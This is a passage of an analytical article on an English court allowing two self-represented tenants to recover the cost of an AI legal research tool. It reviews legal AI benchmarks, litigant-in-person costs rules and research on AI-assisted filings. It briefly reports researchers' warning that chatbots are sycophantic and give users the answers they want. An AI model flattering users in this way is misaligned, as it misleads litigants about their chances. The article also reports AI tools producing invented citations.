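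A more recent comparison is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems. Law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions on US law with model answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing where it came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the mark, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

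The specialist products and ChatGPT both scored an average of 80% for accuracy. ChatGPT was more accurate on five of the ten types of question and level on another. Answers could earn partial marks, so an average of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. The accuracy figures exclude unanswered questions. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned nothing for four questions and Midpage nothing for three.

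The specialist products scored an average of 6 percentage points higher on sources. Since sources counted for 40% of the mark, this lead added only 2.4 points overall. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, ahead of the lawyers on 69%.

For someone preparing an appeal, the specialist products' 2.4-point lead on sources is more important than it looks. A judge needs to know which authority supports an argument, so a correct answer with a poor source may be of little use in court. But ChatGPT had better sources for questions that depended on the latest information. Vals AI attributes this to ChatGPT searching the open web, while legal products often keep to their own databases.

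Several features of the test limit how much it can say about the tenants' choice:

- Vals AI tested ChatGPT Team, a paid product for businesses. The results do not show how a free chatbot would have performed, although that is the alternative most people would have used.
- Each product answered single questions, with no follow-up and no use of its features for longer tasks, whereas the tenants used an agent.
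- The test did not cover finding material to support a particular argument, which was a large part of what the tenants needed.
- All the questions were about US law.

The choice of products may also have affected the result. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders appeared. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major supplier took part but did not want its results made public. Vals AI let suppliers withdraw before publication. Companies have more reason to withdraw bad results than good ones, so the published scores may overstate how well specialist products perform as a group.

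Two of those market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, did badly in a later test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested their survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states, such as whether a state has a particular type of programme. The researchers compared the answers with tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand. They also tested STARA, a research program that some of them had helped to build, and included the best result from an earlier test of general language models with a standard document search.

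| System | Correct answers | Share of existing laws found | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with document search | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Afane and colleagues also give the general model's accuracy as 70% in their abstract, which would widen its lead over the two commercial tools. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI came close to doing that, reporting 596 laws that were not in the official tables. Lexis+ AI instead missed most of the laws that existed.

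Some of STARA's apparent mistakes were laws that the government lawyers had overlooked, and correcting for this raised its score from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so only the 83% is a fair comparison. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so they had to cut most of the background they gave to the other systems. A survey of 50 states is also very different from an appeal about one tenancy agreement. Vals AI included only one such survey question, and all its participants struggled with it.

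Even so, the gap between STARA and the two commercial tools was far larger than any gap Vals AI found between specialist products and ChatGPT. A buyer would have learned more from knowing which legal product it was than from knowing only that it was a legal product. The provider of the tenants' tool remains unidentified, so neither test can show whether that tool was good.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review published in July, gives another reason for caution, which is that existing studies measure different things, including hallucinations, errors in commercial products, and whether readers prefer an AI answer to a human one. In one study on contract law, the subject of the tenants' appeal, law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors, but people can prefer an answer that is wrong. Another study tested whether models could spot errors inserted into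 the citations in legal briefs, and newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones.

A specialist tool can also produce mistakes that are difficult for someone without legal training to catch. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes asking the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis about temporary insanity as a defence in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the public defender read the case and found that it did not support the answer. Lawyers can also fail to check. Clarkslegal's *Litigation and Artificial Intelligence* describes *Cork v Smith* (2026), in which the High Court publicly admonished a law firm and two of its solicitors over misleading letters to the court. A junior solicitor had produced the letters with an AI tool the firm was piloting.

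There is some evidence that legal products find better sources than a good general chatbot, but very little that they give more accurate answers. Both kinds of product have changed a great deal since July 2025. The strongest practical argument for a specialist tool in England may be its collection of documents. A general chatbot with web search can find the many English judgments that are free online, but textbooks for practising lawyers and edited law reports usually aren't free, so a legal product that includes them has an advantage. We don't know whether the tenants' product included them.

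The tenants had to show that the purchase was sensible, not that they had bought the most accurate tool available. People without legal training could reasonably rely on the courts' warnings about free chatbots without first reading the research. The factor is therefore better evidence of the tenants' care than of the product's quality. Without it, they might still have recovered something, but would have found it much harder to justify paying £1,488 when general chatbots were so much cheaper.

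### Whether the judge relied on hindsight

People decide whether to spend money on a case before they know how it will end. In *Francis v Francis and Dickerson* (1956), Sachs J said that a court should judge an expense from the position of a sensible solicitor, using what the solicitor knew at the time. The same principle should apply to litigants in person, with some allowance for their lack of legal training. Yet Sweeting J relied partly on the quality of the tenants' submissions, their success and the tool's contribution, none of which the tenants could have known when they subscribed.

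This could be unfair. Suppose another tenant buys the same tool for the same reasons, finds that it only confirms an argument she had already worked out, and wins. If she has to prove that the tool made a real contribution, she may recover none of its cost, even though her decision was as sensible as Foster and Hitchens's. Courts do not usually treat other disbursements this way. When a solicitor has good reason to commission a surveyor's report and the surveyor finds nothing useful, a client who wins on another point can normally still claim the fee.

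The judge's approach is easier to defend if he used later events as evidence about the tenants' decision to subscribe. A court cannot know exactly what they were thinking at the time, but it can see what they did afterwards. If they used the tool to find authorities and then made a careful argument, they probably bought it for that purpose and had good reason to believe they could use it properly. The court also has to be sure that the expense was for the case, and evidence of use is the natural way to prove that. CPR 44.4 allows the court to consider this evidence because it requires the court to look at all the circumstances.

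That defence works well for the evidence of use, fairly well for the quality of the submissions, and less well for success, since the tenants could have won simply because the association had misread its own agreement. But the judge did not need to rely on success. When the tenants subscribed, they had a possession order against them and a legal point to argue, with no legal aid and no money for a lawyer. A year's access to a product made for the work they now had to do themselves cost about as much as six hours of a solicitor's time. Those facts, together with proof that they used the product for the appeal, would probably have justified the full £1,488 even if their submissions had been much clumsier.

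## What the tenants could claim for their own time

Foster and Hitchens recovered everything they had spent on the AI tool, but Lee reports that the same judgment substantially reduced their claim for their own time. Even when a court accepts all of a self-represented litigant's hours, the award is usually small, because the rules set a low rate for work done by people who are not lawyers. Until the 1970s, these litigants could recover nothing for their time.

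### From no payment to an hourly rate

The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Buckland v Watts* (1970) that lay litigants could not charge for their time, following reasoning from *London Scottish Benefit Society v Chorley* (1884). In *Chorley*, the court let solicitors who had successfully defended themselves charge for their work, since they could have hired another solicitor and claimed the fee from the losing side. Bowen LJ thought that the law could measure professional work in this way, but that a layman's effort depended on "the zeal, the assiduity, or the nervousness of the individual".

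An anxious litigant may spend a week on a letter that a solicitor would write in an hour, and making the loser pay for that week would be harsh. But under the old rule, someone who gave up months to win a good case recovered little more than the court fees.

The Litigants in Person (Costs and Expenses) Act 1975 ended that rule but left the method of calculation to rules of court. Those rules, now in CPR 46.5, limit recovery to time reasonably spent and cap the total, which addresses Bowen LJ's concern about the nervous litigant.

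### Proved loss and the fixed rate

Litigants who cannot prove a financial loss get the fixed rate, which the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 46* puts at £24 an hour.

The rate has rarely changed. It rose from £9.25 to £18 on 1 October 2011, according to the New Law Journal's *Civil way* (2011), then stood at £19 for years before reaching £24 by January 2026. Foster and Hitchens may have started work before the last increase, so it is uncertain whether the £19 or £24 rate applied to them. Over 50 hours, the difference would be £250.

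Solicitors' time costs far more. Judges use guideline hourly rates as a starting point when they assess solicitors' bills, and Today's Family Lawyer's *HMCTS updates solicitor rates* gives the 2026 range as £142 to £579. Even the lowest rate, for the most junior staff in the cheaper parts of the country, is almost six times what a litigant in person gets. Senior judges now raise the guideline rates for inflation. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guideline hourly rates 2026* records increases of 6.66% in January 2024 and 2.28% for 2026. The litigant's rate stays the same until someone amends the practice direction.

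To get more than the fixed rate, a litigant needs evidence of financial loss. Under the practice direction, this should be in writing, and the other side should get a copy at least 24 hours before the hearing that may decide the point. An employee who took unpaid leave can often prove a loss, but one who prepared the case at weekends usually can't. Foster and Hitchens were pensioners, so they probably had no earnings to lose and had to rely on the fixed rate.

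*Litigants in person* explains that, under an earlier version of the rule, a litigant who proved a loss could recover what a legal representative would have recovered for the same work, up to the two-thirds cap. A litigant with a small loss could therefore recover much more than they had lost. CPR 46.5 now ties the award to the amount of loss the litigant proves.

Solicitors Journal's *Ziga v Yarnold* summarises a 2026 Upper Tribunal decision that considered, among other questions, how much proof is enough. Dr Razoq, a locum hospital consultant, had represented his wife and the other appellants. He valued his time at £125 an hour, his professional rate. The costs judge allowed only £19 an hour because Razoq had produced no bank statements, tax returns or accounts.

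The Upper Tribunal held that this was an error of law. The costs judge had listed the missing documents without properly weighing the evidence he did have. Razoq said in an unchallenged witness statement that the case had taken more than 697 hours over four years and had kept him from paid work. The managing director of his staffing agency confirmed that Razoq had been in high demand and had turned work down. That was enough for a self-employed professional who earns only when he works. At £19 an hour, 697 hours come to about £13,200, and at £125, about £87,100.

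### The two-thirds cap

Razoq and the other appellants did not recover £87,100, because the two-thirds cap on everything except disbursements applies to proved losses too.

The Upper Tribunal worked out the cap from what a professional team would have cost:

- £61,335 for a senior solicitor
- £15,120 for a junior fee earner
- a net £11,000 for a barrister.

These add up to £87,455. The other side had to pay two-thirds of that, £58,303, plus disbursements. The costs judge had reached only £47,705, partly because he left out the cost of a barrister and partly because he capped each appellant's costs separately. The Upper Tribunal held that the rule requires a single comparison for everyone on the same side. It also thought solicitors would inevitably have briefed a barrister for a case that complex.

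On that approach, a court should compare a joint claim by two tenants with the cost of one legal team. If a solicitor would have hired a barrister to argue the tenants' appeal, which is likely in the High Court, the barrister's fee raises the cap.

For litigants on the fixed rate of £24 an hour, the cap seldom limits the claim for time. The lowest solicitor's rate in the guidelines is £142 an hour, and two-thirds of that is about £95. At that rate, a litigant would have to spend almost four hours on a task that a court would allow a solicitor one hour to do before the cap had any effect. If the solicitor's rate were £250, it would take almost seven hours. In most cases the paying party will save more by arguing that the hours were excessive than by arguing about the cap.

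When the litigant has also paid for legal services, a barrister's fee of a few thousand pounds can easily take the total over the cap. The cap does not apply to disbursements, so classifying the tenants' subscription as one could increase the amount they recovered, even though nobody disputed how much they had paid.

### An invented bill, step by step

The figures in this example are invented. A retired woman wins an appeal without a lawyer. She claims for 80 hours of her own time, a £300 court fee and £1,200 for a year's subscription to an AI research tool. She did no other work with the tool. The court assesses the claim as follows:

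1. **Time.** She has no lost earnings, so her rate is £24 an hour, and her 80 hours come to £1,920. The court decides that 50 hours were reasonable and allows £1,200.
2. **The cap.** The court would have allowed a solicitor 12 hours at £250, or £3,000. Two-thirds of that is £2,000, so the £1,200 for her time is within the cap.
3. **Disbursements.** The court fee is a disbursement. If the subscription is one as well, the court adds both in full, as long as they are reasonable.
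4. **The total.** The court then checks that the overall figure is proportionate to what was at stake in the appeal.

The outcome depends on how the court classifies the subscription in the third step:

| | Payment for legal services | Disbursement | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | £1,200 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Subscription, if subject to the cap | £1,200 | – | – |
| Subtotal after the £2,000 cap | £2,000 | £1,200 | £1,200 |
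| Court fee | £300 | £300 | £300 |
| Subscription, if outside the cap | – | £1,200 | – |
| **Total** | **£2,300** | **£2,700** | **£1,500** |

She gets £400 more when the subscription is treated as a disbursement than she would if it were treated as a payment for legal services, and £1,200 more than if it were treated as an overhead.

The £400 difference disappears if the court decides, as in *Ziga*, that a solicitor would have briefed a barrister, and adds £1,500 for the fee. The professional cost then rises to £4,500 and the cap to £3,000. Her time and subscription together come to £2,400, which is now below the cap, so she recovers £2,700 under either label. The £1,200 difference between the disbursement and overhead labels is the same whatever the cap. For Foster and Hitchens too, avoiding the overhead label was probably worth the full £1,488, while the choice between the other two labels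 may have made no difference.

### Whether time saved by AI should reduce the hours

The losing side in the invented appeal may feel that it is paying twice for legal research, because the woman recovers £1,200 for a tool that is supposed to make research faster and another £1,200 for hours that include research.

Deducting the hours the tool saved would be wrong, because she can claim only for hours she worked. If the tool cut her work from 70 hours to 50, her claim already excludes the 20 hours saved. Deducting them from the 50 would count the same saving twice.

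The tool can still affect which of the 50 hours were reasonable. If she spent 15 of them searching by hand for cases that the tool had already found, a court could fairly refuse to award costs for most of those hours. It should be more reluctant to cut the time she spent reading the cases. Courts expect AI users to check the results, and a litigant with no legal training may need a whole evening to find out whether one decision supports her argument. Other work, such as going through her own correspondence or attending the hearing, takes about as long with the tool as without it.

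She also has to be careful about how she describes the split of work between herself and the agent. If she says the agent did nearly everything, the price looks like good value, but her 50 hours become hard to believe. The subscription also starts to look like a payment for someone else to do a solicitor's work, which defeated most of Agassi's claim. Saying she did nearly everything herself protects her hours, but she may then struggle to explain why she needed a £1,200 tool. Lee suggests that anyone preparing or challenging a bill should ask what the technology did and what work was left to the person using it. A dated record that separates searching, reading, drafting and checking would do much to answer that.

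In the passages that Rose quotes, Sweeting J did not discuss whether the subscription should have shortened the tenants' work, and he did not link the tool to the cut in their claim for time. Those passages therefore give no basis for concluding that the tenants gave up hours in return for the £1,488.

He would have found it difficult to justify the subscription on time savings alone. At £24 an hour, the tool had to save the tenants 62 hours before the housing association was any better off, and at £19 it had to save 78. A solicitor charging £250 an hour would cover the same price by saving six. The association might well have paid less if Foster and Hitchens had done all their research by hand, because the rules allow so little for a litigant's hour that almost any product is expensive by comparison. A court that allowed the cost of such tools only when they reduced the bill would therefore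 refuse most litigants in person, including some whose submissions were much better because they used one.

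## Equality of arms and the effect of AI on self-represented cases

The subscription probably did not save the housing association any money, so making it pay needs another justification. Sweeting J relied partly on equality of arms. Under CPR 1.1, judges must try to ensure that the parties are on an equal footing and can participate fully in the case. That does not require equal resources. In *Steel and Morris v United Kingdom* (2005), two campaigners had defended a libel claim by McDonald's without legal aid, and the European Court of Human Rights held that their trial had been unfair. The court said that a state need not make the two sides completely equal, but each must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without a substantial disadvantage.

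### The judge's argument

The passages that Rose quotes contain an argument in four steps:

1. Legal professionals can use their "standing artificial intelligence resources", meaning tools they already have, in support of a case.
2. If litigants in person could not recover the cost of similar tools, the costs rules would in effect stop them from using any.
3. That "would do nothing to encourage equality of arms".
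4. It might also deprive the court of the help it gets when people use AI responsibly.

Sweeting J made these points "in general terms" and treated the claim as one to be decided on its own facts. He did not hold that fairness alone entitles a litigant to recover the price of a tool. That would have been difficult after *Campbell*, in which access-to-justice arguments did not help a litigant who had paid a Jersey lawyer. A judge can use equality of arms to help choose between two plausible readings of CPR 46.5, but not as a substitute for the rule.

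### Lawyers recover the cost of AI only through their rates

The association could have replied that losing parties do not pay separately for lawyers' AI tools either. A winning solicitor recovers that cost through the hourly rate, if at all, and the guideline rates do not depend on how much a firm spends on AI.

A losing party pays much less towards a research tool when the winner used a solicitor. Suppose a firm pays £1,488 a year for each solicitor's access to a tool, and each solicitor bills 1,200 hours. The tool then costs £1.24 per billed hour, so the losing party in a 12-hour case contributes about £15 towards it. The housing association had to pay 100 times as much for two tenants to have similar access.

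But a litigant in person has no other clients to share the price with, and the same 12 hours of a solicitor's time would cost the loser £3,000 at £250 an hour. Sweeting J was also comparing who can use the tools, not how each side recovers its money. A solicitor can use a research tool on a minor dispute without weighing the price, because the firm has already paid. A litigant in person has to decide whether one case justifies a subscription. The judge was right that this is a disadvantage, though recovering the cost after the case removes only part of it.

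### A refund comes too late for some litigants

Some litigants can use such tools even without a right to recover the cost. Foster and Hitchens bought theirs before any court had ruled on the point, which they could do because a relative lent them the money. The ruling doesn't help a tenant with no savings and nobody to borrow from pay for the subscription when it is due, because a costs order comes at the end of the case and only to the winner.

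The prospect of a refund can still affect the decision to buy. If a litigant has an even chance of winning and would recover the full price after a win, the average cost of a £1,488 subscription falls to £744. With an 80% chance it falls to about £298, and with a 20% chance only to about £1,190. Recovery therefore helps people with strong cases most, as a costs rule should. The actual saving is smaller because a winner may not recover the full amount. Relatives may also be more willing to lend if they expect the other side to repay the loan.

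It works less well if people misjudge their chances. In Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, Australian researchers warn that chatbots are much more sycophantic than people and, unlike lawyers, have no duty to give unwelcome advice. They describe a former Aldi employee who relied on AI-generated arguments in an unfair dismissal claim. Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, took the unusual step of ordering him to pay A$1,230 in costs because he should have realised that the claim would fail. Someone in his position might buy a research tool, wrongly expecting to recover its cost.

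Many litigants already use free chatbots. If courts refused to let them recover the cost of specialist tools, people would probably use the free ones instead of giving up AI. How much that matters depends on how much better the specialist tools are, and tests of their accuracy have given mixed results.

### Who has to pay

A not-for-profit landlord that has to pay winning tenants' costs has less to spend on homes. In another case the loser could be a small charity or an individual. For example, two neighbours without lawyers might have a boundary dispute, and one might buy a research tool and win. Ordering the other to pay for the tool would benefit the side that was better equipped, so equality of arms would be a poor reason for the order.

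The winner would have to rely on the usual justification for costs orders, which does not depend on the loser's wealth. The losing neighbour would have owed much more if the winner had used a solicitor, but the court could still refuse the £1,488 as disproportionate to a dispute over a strip of garden.

The housing association's warning about wider implications concerned future cases, which could together become expensive. A large landlord that lost 20 cases a year to tenants with subscriptions at this price would pay £29,760 for the subscriptions. However, it would pay nothing in the cases it won, and losing to 20 tenants with solicitors would cost it far more.

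A more serious problem is that, although a paying party can demand evidence that the litigant used the tool for the case, a landlord may pay even a weak claim of this size because disputing it could cost more than £1,488 in solicitors' fees. Judges can limit this risk by dealing with the item in a few minutes at a summary assessment, as they do with other small expenses.

### What judges say about AI-written documents

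Senior judges have supported the last step of the argument, that responsible use of AI helps the court. Law Gazette reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, described AI-generated submissions by litigants in person as "often, if not always, more concise" and thought they made more sense. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary of England and Wales, told a House of Lords committee that AI "can really help litigants in person have access to justice" by assisting with drafting.

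The same Law Gazette article describes an employment tribunal case in which the apparent use of AI did not help the claimant. The claimant, known as CX, had won £53,782.86 after the tribunal upheld complaints of sex discrimination, harassment and discrimination over vegan beliefs. CX then asked the tribunal to reconsider the award and sent four documents totalling 47 pages. Employment Judge Annand thought AI had written them and found them long, "highly repetitive" and hard to understand in places. She refused the application because it had no reasonable prospect of success, and said a single document in the claimant's own words would have been easier to follow.

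CX had already won a substantial claim, so people with strong cases can file documents like these too. Brett Dixon, the president of the Law Society, makes a similar complaint about length in *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber. He says that 60 rambling AI-written pages can now replace three pages written with human judgement, and that self-represented people in particular take up judges' time in this way. The report adds that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has proposed that witnesses in civil cases declare that no AI tool generated or influenced their evidence.

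Vos and Annand may both be right, because a language model can shorten a muddled draft or turn a short point into 20 pages, depending on what the user asks for and how much they cut. Foster and Hitchens, who had only one question of law to argue, produced the kind of submissions Vos had in mind.

People who rely on AI to start a claim face harder choices, such as which court to use and what facts to set out. Horwich Farrelly, a law firm, describes a claimant who used a chatbot to draft claims for defamation, unfair dismissal and breach of contract, and brought them in the County Court. The court had no power to hear the defamation and unfair dismissal claims, and it struck out the contract claim for lack of detail. The claimant lost the £10,000 issue fee and had to pay costs, for a total of about £20,000.

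Using a legal product does not remove the risk. *AI in the dock* (Laight and Laver, 2026), written by two lawyers, describes a County Court claim for an injury at work. The litigant in person had relied extensively on Grapple Law, an AI platform for legal help, and the court struck out his claim after he failed to comply with the Civil Procedure Rules. The insurer NFU Mutual had supported the defence and suspected fraud, so the platform may not have been his main problem. Horwich Farrelly acted against the litigant in its own example, and law firms have an interest in warning people against doing without lawyers. But their accounts show what an opponent has to deal with when AI-drafted claims go wrong.

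### Fabricated citations

Invented authorities are the best-documented harm. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *38 UK cases involving hallucinations AI or otherwise*, one barrister had identified 38 UK cases involving hallucinated material by early 2026, whether from AI or another source.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism later searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases of AI misuse in England and Wales in 2026, according to CNews' *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026), a Russian report on the investigation. The Bureau shared its findings with the Guardian. Most often the people who had used AI were representing themselves, but the cases also involved lawyers and a police officer. These cases may overlap with the earlier 38, so adding the two totals could count some cases twice.

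A research database described in Hindustan Times lists 295 Australian cases in which a court or tribunal identified a problem with someone's use of AI, and 81% of them involved self-represented litigants. The problems include not only invented citations but also real but irrelevant law and inaccurate witness statements.

None of these counts gives an error rate. They include only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a judge mentioned it in a published decision, and nobody knows how many litigants used AI without trouble. Litigants in person might also appear more often because more of them use AI without checking its output, or because judges and opponents look more closely at their documents.

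A single case can still waste a lot of time. 2 Hare Court (2026), a barristers' chambers, describes *Rafique v HMRC*, in which a taxpayer without a lawyer sent a tax tribunal a list of authorities. Someone had to look up each one to find that most did not exist, did not support his argument, or were out of date because of later decisions. Guidance issued by the judiciary in October 2025 says that judges who suspect a chatbot helped to prepare a document should ask what checks the litigant made and remind litigants that they are responsible for what they file. However, Solicitors Journal's *AI and the evolving risks to justice* notes that people who find the law opaque are the most likely to turn to AI and probably the least able to check it.

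### Whether AI has increased the number of cases

Some litigants do well with AI. *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026) describes how an Oxford doctoral student beat an energy company. To find out what usually happens, researchers need records of many cases, and the largest studies so far use US federal court records.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with at least one side without a lawyer was about 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number with lawyers on both sides did not fall.

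Almost all of the growth came from people who started cases. The number of self-represented claimants roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Foster and Hitchens were defendants, sued by their landlord, so they were not typical of the people behind the increase.

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing. The average number of entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from 16.9 to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025, an increase of 38%. Since there were also more cases, the total per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries, so self-represented people were not the only cause of the extra work. The courts did not take longer to finish cases.

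To check whether AI was involved, the researchers ran 200 complaints (the documents that start a case) from each year between 2019 and 2026 through a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, and self-represented people were underrepresented in it.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much of the rise in self-represented filings to AI. These filings had begun to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and had also risen by 42% between 2008 and 2012. Household debt was growing, and in 2025 the federal government cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. The paper also questions the reliability of AI detectors, partly because they can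 mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text.

Economic conditions could plausibly explain part of the increase, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused it. The criticism of the detector is weaker, because a tool that regularly misclassified human legal writing as AI-generated would have flagged more than one complaint in 800 from before ChatGPT. It could still have missed AI text that people had rewritten, in which case the true share is higher.

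There is much less evidence from England. 2 Hare Court quotes the High Court's judgment in *R (Bea)* (2026). The judge made a civil restraint order, which limits a person's freedom to bring further claims, and said the court had received 35% more public law cases in a year, after a similar rise the year before. The chambers sees a connection with AI, but the figure covers all the court's public law cases, including those with lawyers. DWF's *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026) reports that Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, spoke of an "avalanche of legal spam".

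The rule that the loser pays may discourage weak claims more in England than in the United States, but Australian experience suggests that it does not discourage all of them. In the Federal Court of Australia, where the loser often pays, applications by self-represented people have risen sharply, and many are appeals by people who had already lost in a lower court or tribunal.

### Whether AI-assisted litigants do better

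More cases would improve access to justice if the people bringing them had sound claims and won. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tested this with 12,842 complaints by self-represented people in civil rights cases and some other federal statutory cases. He scored each complaint on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged those with high scores. The table compares flagged and unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, excluding those written on standard court forms.

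| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, where the court gave a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work, but courts dismissed them more often and earlier. The difference in wins means little, since only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment and claimants won about three of them. The comparison also can't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weak claims may be more likely to use AI, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on, and some unflagged complaints were probably AI-assisted too. Many recent cases were still running, so the outcomes cover only cases that had ended.

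Shah and Levy found little change in results overall. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and dismissals rose from 60% to 63%. The Georgetown critic takes the first two changes as a sign that people without lawyers are doing better. But a dismissal is usually a defeat, and losses and dismissals together fell only slightly, from 79% to 76%. Fewer than 1% of cases ended in a clear win. Cohen-Sasson points out that if the success rate stays the same while the number of cases grows, more people still win.

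He also found that courts had waived the filing fee, which they do for people who cannot afford it, in 42.3% of self-represented cases before ChatGPT and 35.9% afterwards. Because the number of cases grew by 55%, the number with a waiver must still have grown by about 30%. Poorer people therefore went to court more often, but they made up a smaller share of those without lawyers. Easier access to AI does not necessarily help people who cannot afford a lawyer, the group Sweeting J had in mind.

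The American researchers could not tell which product a litigant had used, or whether anyone had paid for it. Their results mostly reflect what happens when anyone can draft a claim at almost no cost, and an English court would not change that by refusing to allow the price of a £1,488 subscription. Allowing it also does little to encourage weak claims directly, because people who lose must pay for their own tools and usually their opponent's costs too.

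The risk is greater with people who file far too much and still win, because they have a costs order to claim under. CPR 44.4 allows the court to consider the parties' conduct. If a winning litigant had filed 60 repetitive pages, a judge could disallow both the cost of the tool that produced them and the hours spent on them.

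## Whether lawyers who use AI should recover less

A litigant who has to pay the other side's legal fees may argue that AI should have reduced them. A US federal appeals court rejected that argument on 30 October 2026, about three weeks before the tenants' ruling, and an English judge had rejected a similar one earlier that year. The US court accepted that AI can reduce the fair cost of a case, but it wanted evidence that these lawyers had charged for too many hours.

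### *Flux Drive* and the missing evidence

Flux Drive makes equipment for industrial motors. In 2024 it sued several people, including Michael Sparks, a former senior design engineer, over the alleged theft of its trade secrets. According to National Law Review's *Forum Contacts Must be Linked to Alleged Trade Secret Misappropriation*, Flux Drive said that Sparks had conspired with John Rong, Rong's wife Leigh Wang and a company called Zyrcon Global Strategies to pass its technology to a Chinese manufacturer. It said that Rong had acted as the go-between and that $23,000 had gone into Sparks's bank account in Colorado. Rong and Wang, who lived in Illinois, said that the money was a short-term loan, which Sparks had repaid within a month.

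The federal court in Colorado dismissed the claims against these three defendants for lack of personal jurisdiction, meaning their links with Colorado did not give the court power over them in this dispute. It therefore never decided whether they had helped to steal anything. US litigants ordinarily pay their own lawyers, but a Colorado statute makes the claimant pay the defendant's reasonable fees when a court dismisses certain claims at this early stage. Flux Drive appealed to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, and lost on both the dismissal and the fees.

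The trial court had awarded $114,663 after examining the time records of the defendants' law firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, according to *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* (Weld, 2026) gives a figure of $183,000, which is probably a total, since National Law Review mentions more than one fee award.

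Flux Drive complained that the firm had billed for routine tasks and that its use of AI should have lowered the bill. The defendants replied that lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research and that Flux Drive could not identify any inflated time entry or unnecessary task.

Judge Carolyn McHugh, writing for all three judges, agreed with the defendants. As Colliander reports, she held that Flux Drive had not shown that the use of AI made the hours the lawyers worked unreasonable. The court acknowledged that AI and other digital research tools can reduce the hours a case needs, and therefore the fee. But lawyers have an ethical duty to verify the cases they cite, and a party who says that a bill is inflated has to prove it, which Flux Drive had produced no evidence to do.

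As with the hours of a litigant in person, an accurate time record already leaves out any time that AI saved, so a court that deducted it would count the saving twice. Flux Drive therefore needed to show something more, for example that the firm had recorded hours nobody worked or that its lawyers had repeated by hand what the tool had already done properly.

A losing party could find such evidence in the records. Nine hours spent checking five citations would need an explanation, as would two lawyers billing for the same search. The losing party could also compare the bill with its own. If its lawyers had opposed the same application in half the time, a judge might reasonably ask why the winner's lawyers needed twice as long.

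The burden is still heavy, because the firm knows how it used AI and its opponent usually doesn't. An entry such as "legal research, 4.2 hours" does not show whether the lawyer spent the time searching, reading or correcting a poor draft. Courts could make challenges fairer by requiring a firm that claims fees to state which tasks involved AI and how its lawyers checked the output, but the losing party would probably pay for preparing that statement. For a bill of this size, the judge may only need to ask about the few entries that look too long.

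### How much time checking takes

In February 2026, the Tenth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay an opponent $1,000 over a document containing cases invented by ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* quotes Judge Hartz calling the checking of authorities "an attorney's fundamental duty to the court". Colliander adds that the court has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human has checked every citation, quotation and legal analysis. Judges who punish lawyers for failing to check can hardly stop them from charging for the time that checking takes.

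English lawyers have similar duties. Regan (2026), in *Illuminating judgments*, describes an Upper Tribunal decision on invented citations in immigration cases. Lawyers who start a judicial review there must now sign a statement that each authority exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the argument. The tribunal also warned that lawyers who skip these checks waste their opponents' time, which can lead to larger awards of costs. An hour of checking may therefore save the losing party money, even though it appears on the bill.

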